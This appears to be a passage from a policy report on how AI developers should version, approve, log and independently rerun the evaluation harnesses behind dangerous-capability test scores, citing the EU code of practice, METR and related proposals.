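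Scores that depend on a scaffold are the easiest to misread. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified's software tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 72–75% with xAI's own scaffold. Both figures can be correct, but reporting either as "Grok 4's score" without naming the scaffold is misleading. More broadly, California's legislature found in SB 53 that not all developers' safety reports were consistent and sufficient.

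### Forms that ask for the harness

Researchers have proposed forms to fill this gap. One is Li and colleagues' GRID card, which describes one model's score on one benchmark. It starts with the exact settings: the prompt template, sampling, number of worked examples, scoring method, numerical precision and a hash of the model's weights. It then gives the score, the range of scores under other reasonable settings, and how often the model's pass or fail verdict changes between them. It ends by listing everything the evaluator did not vary.

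That last field is unusual and valuable because, without it, a reader can't tell a setting that made no difference from one that nobody tried. But the card has no field for the harness version, and the faults in Li and colleagues' harness show why it needs one. Besides cutting off questions, version 2.2 looked for a yes-or-no answer only in the first 64 to 96 characters of some replies. Cards for versions 2.2 and 3.0 would list identical settings, even though some scores changed a lot between them. The planned data release records the code version beside every result, so adding it to the card would be easy.

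Li and colleagues warn that the card is a research tool and not ready for regulators. A developer could make a fragile result look solid by choosing only similar settings and reporting that the score hardly varied. They suggest that someone other than the developer should control the card if governments are to rely on it. They would also add details of the deployed product, such as its system prompt and content filters.

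Zhang and colleagues want evaluators to disclose how the harness builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks outputs. They would accept comparisons between models only if the evaluator either runs every model under one disclosed harness or varies models and harnesses systematically and reports the effect of each. They don't ask everyone to use the same harness, because any standard harness suits some models better than others.

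Neither proposal was written for dangerous-capability tests. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is broader and does ask for commit hashes, but it is only advice. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes one blueprint for federal AI rules on more basic grounds, arguing that its severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all depend on methods that don't yet exist, so lawmakers would have to develop these in the right order. By that logic, version reporting could come first, because a developer can name its harness and list its changes before experts agree on the best test for biological risk.

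### Blocking results from unapproved versions

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before the company can launch it. The launch system could read the harness hash in each safety result and reject the result if that version isn't on an approved list. It should also check whether anyone has since suspended the evaluation record, because an approved version can turn out to be faulty.

The gate works only if the harness writes the hash into the record automatically. If an employee can type in a score, the launch system is checking only what that person entered. Someone outside the product team should control the approved list. One arrangement recommended in the EU code offers a model: it has a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or product development monitor risk management.

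Developers also need a way to approve urgent fixes. Otherwise engineers may keep using a version they know is broken because no other version is approved. An emergency approval could cover one model for a few weeks while the remaining regression tests and any bridging comparison run.

Under a government gate such as the one in the MONITOR Act, the developer and the verification organisation could use different harnesses and get scores on opposite sides of the limit. Unless they had compared the harnesses beforehand, they would be arguing about the software just when the company wanted to launch.

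### Change logs and notices

A public change log lets people who have already used a result find out that it has changed. Each entry should identify the test, the old and new harness versions, the affected models, both scores and the reason for the change. The old score must stay visible. METR's dated log of corrections does much of this.

The EU code's changelog goes to the AI Office. Companies must publish summaries of their Model Reports and updates only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive material. Some secrecy is justified, since describing a scoring fault in a weapons test could reveal a correct answer. Version numbers and scores are usually less sensitive, so a developer could publish those and give the details to the regulator.

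A regulator needs a private notice when a developer suspends or withdraws a record that supports a current release, but not for every change. The FDA has an urgent route and an annual route for reporting manufacturing changes, and a similar split could work here. The developer could report a suspension or withdrawal within five business days and put everything else in its regular report. The five days should run from the discovery of the fault, so that internal approval can't delay the notice.

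Developers will be more willing to send notices if doing so doesn't count against them. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a regulator could treat reports of harness faults the same way. The regulator would also need staff who can understand the notices. The code's chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and noted that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

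### Reruns by outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can run the developer's own harness to check whether the record is accurate, but this will reproduce any fault in the code. An independently written harness can expose such a fault, though a different score may only reflect different prompts or tools. A thorough evaluator would run the developer's harness on a random sample of tasks and the independent one on the tests whose scores are closest to a limit.

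The EU code already gives independent evaluators some of what they need to revalidate a harness. To support monitoring after release, signatories give them free access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available and versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators also need the harness, the stored outputs and enough computing power, which model access doesn't include.

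A company doesn't have to give outsiders access to a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, even though that safety claim may rest on a harness comparison that outsiders ought to check. Monitoring after release ends when the company retires the model. A later review might need the retired model as a baseline, so the company should keep its weights and agree to run specific tests on request.

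Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, a standard that is hard to meet if the company is also the client. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor or the records to be rerun.

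### The objection from speed and cost

Drug manufacturers can manage changes carefully because their methods may stay the same for years. AI developers may change a harness every week and release several models a year. If every update required full revalidation, testing would always lag behind the software.

Harnesses may well change more often. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated system that rewrote a coding agent's harness and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They also cite a developer's view that assumptions built into harnesses go out of date faster than models improve. An approval process designed for a few human edits a month might not be able to handle hundreds proposed by software.

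The time a rerun takes varies widely. Li and colleagues reran all 612 of their results after fixing their harness, at an average of about 430 seconds per configuration. That comes to about 73 hours if the average includes repeated runs, or 211 hours if each of the 1,764 runs took that long, so one machine with a consumer-grade graphics processor could do the work in three to nine days. But these were small models answering short questions. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model on long agent tasks. Under the EU code, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most evaluations, including the time to design or adapt them, fix bugs and analyse the results.

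Suppose a developer updates its harness 50 times a year and a full agent evaluation takes two weeks. Rerunning it after every update would take 100 weeks a year for each model. If 40 of the updates affect only displays, documentation or code that the automated tests fully cover, eight affect scoring, and two affect prompts or tools, only the last two need full reruns. Each scoring update needs a replay of stored outputs, which might take a day, including time for someone to read the changed verdicts. The total falls to about four weeks of running and eight days of replay.

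These numbers are invented, and a developer that changes its scaffold every month would save much less. But it could group the changes. Its product teams can update their tools every week while the safety team adopts a new harness version once a quarter, with exceptions for serious faults. Very little in a dangerous-capability test has to change weekly. The main drawback is that the safety team may miss a better scaffold for up to three months, so it should also try important new scaffolds on the tests whose results are closest to their limits.

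Some of the cost of revalidation isn't extra, because the EU code already requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough computing power for reruns and enough engineering support to find software bugs that might make a model look less capable than it is. A company that has budgeted for this can use the same staff and machines to revalidate its harness.

Automation helps least when an engineer finds a serious fault a few days before a launch. Replay may show within hours that the old score was too low, but if the agent also has to be rerun, the company must wait or launch without the new results. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It could still launch on time if its other evidence is strong enough, or restrict access to the model until the rerun finishes.
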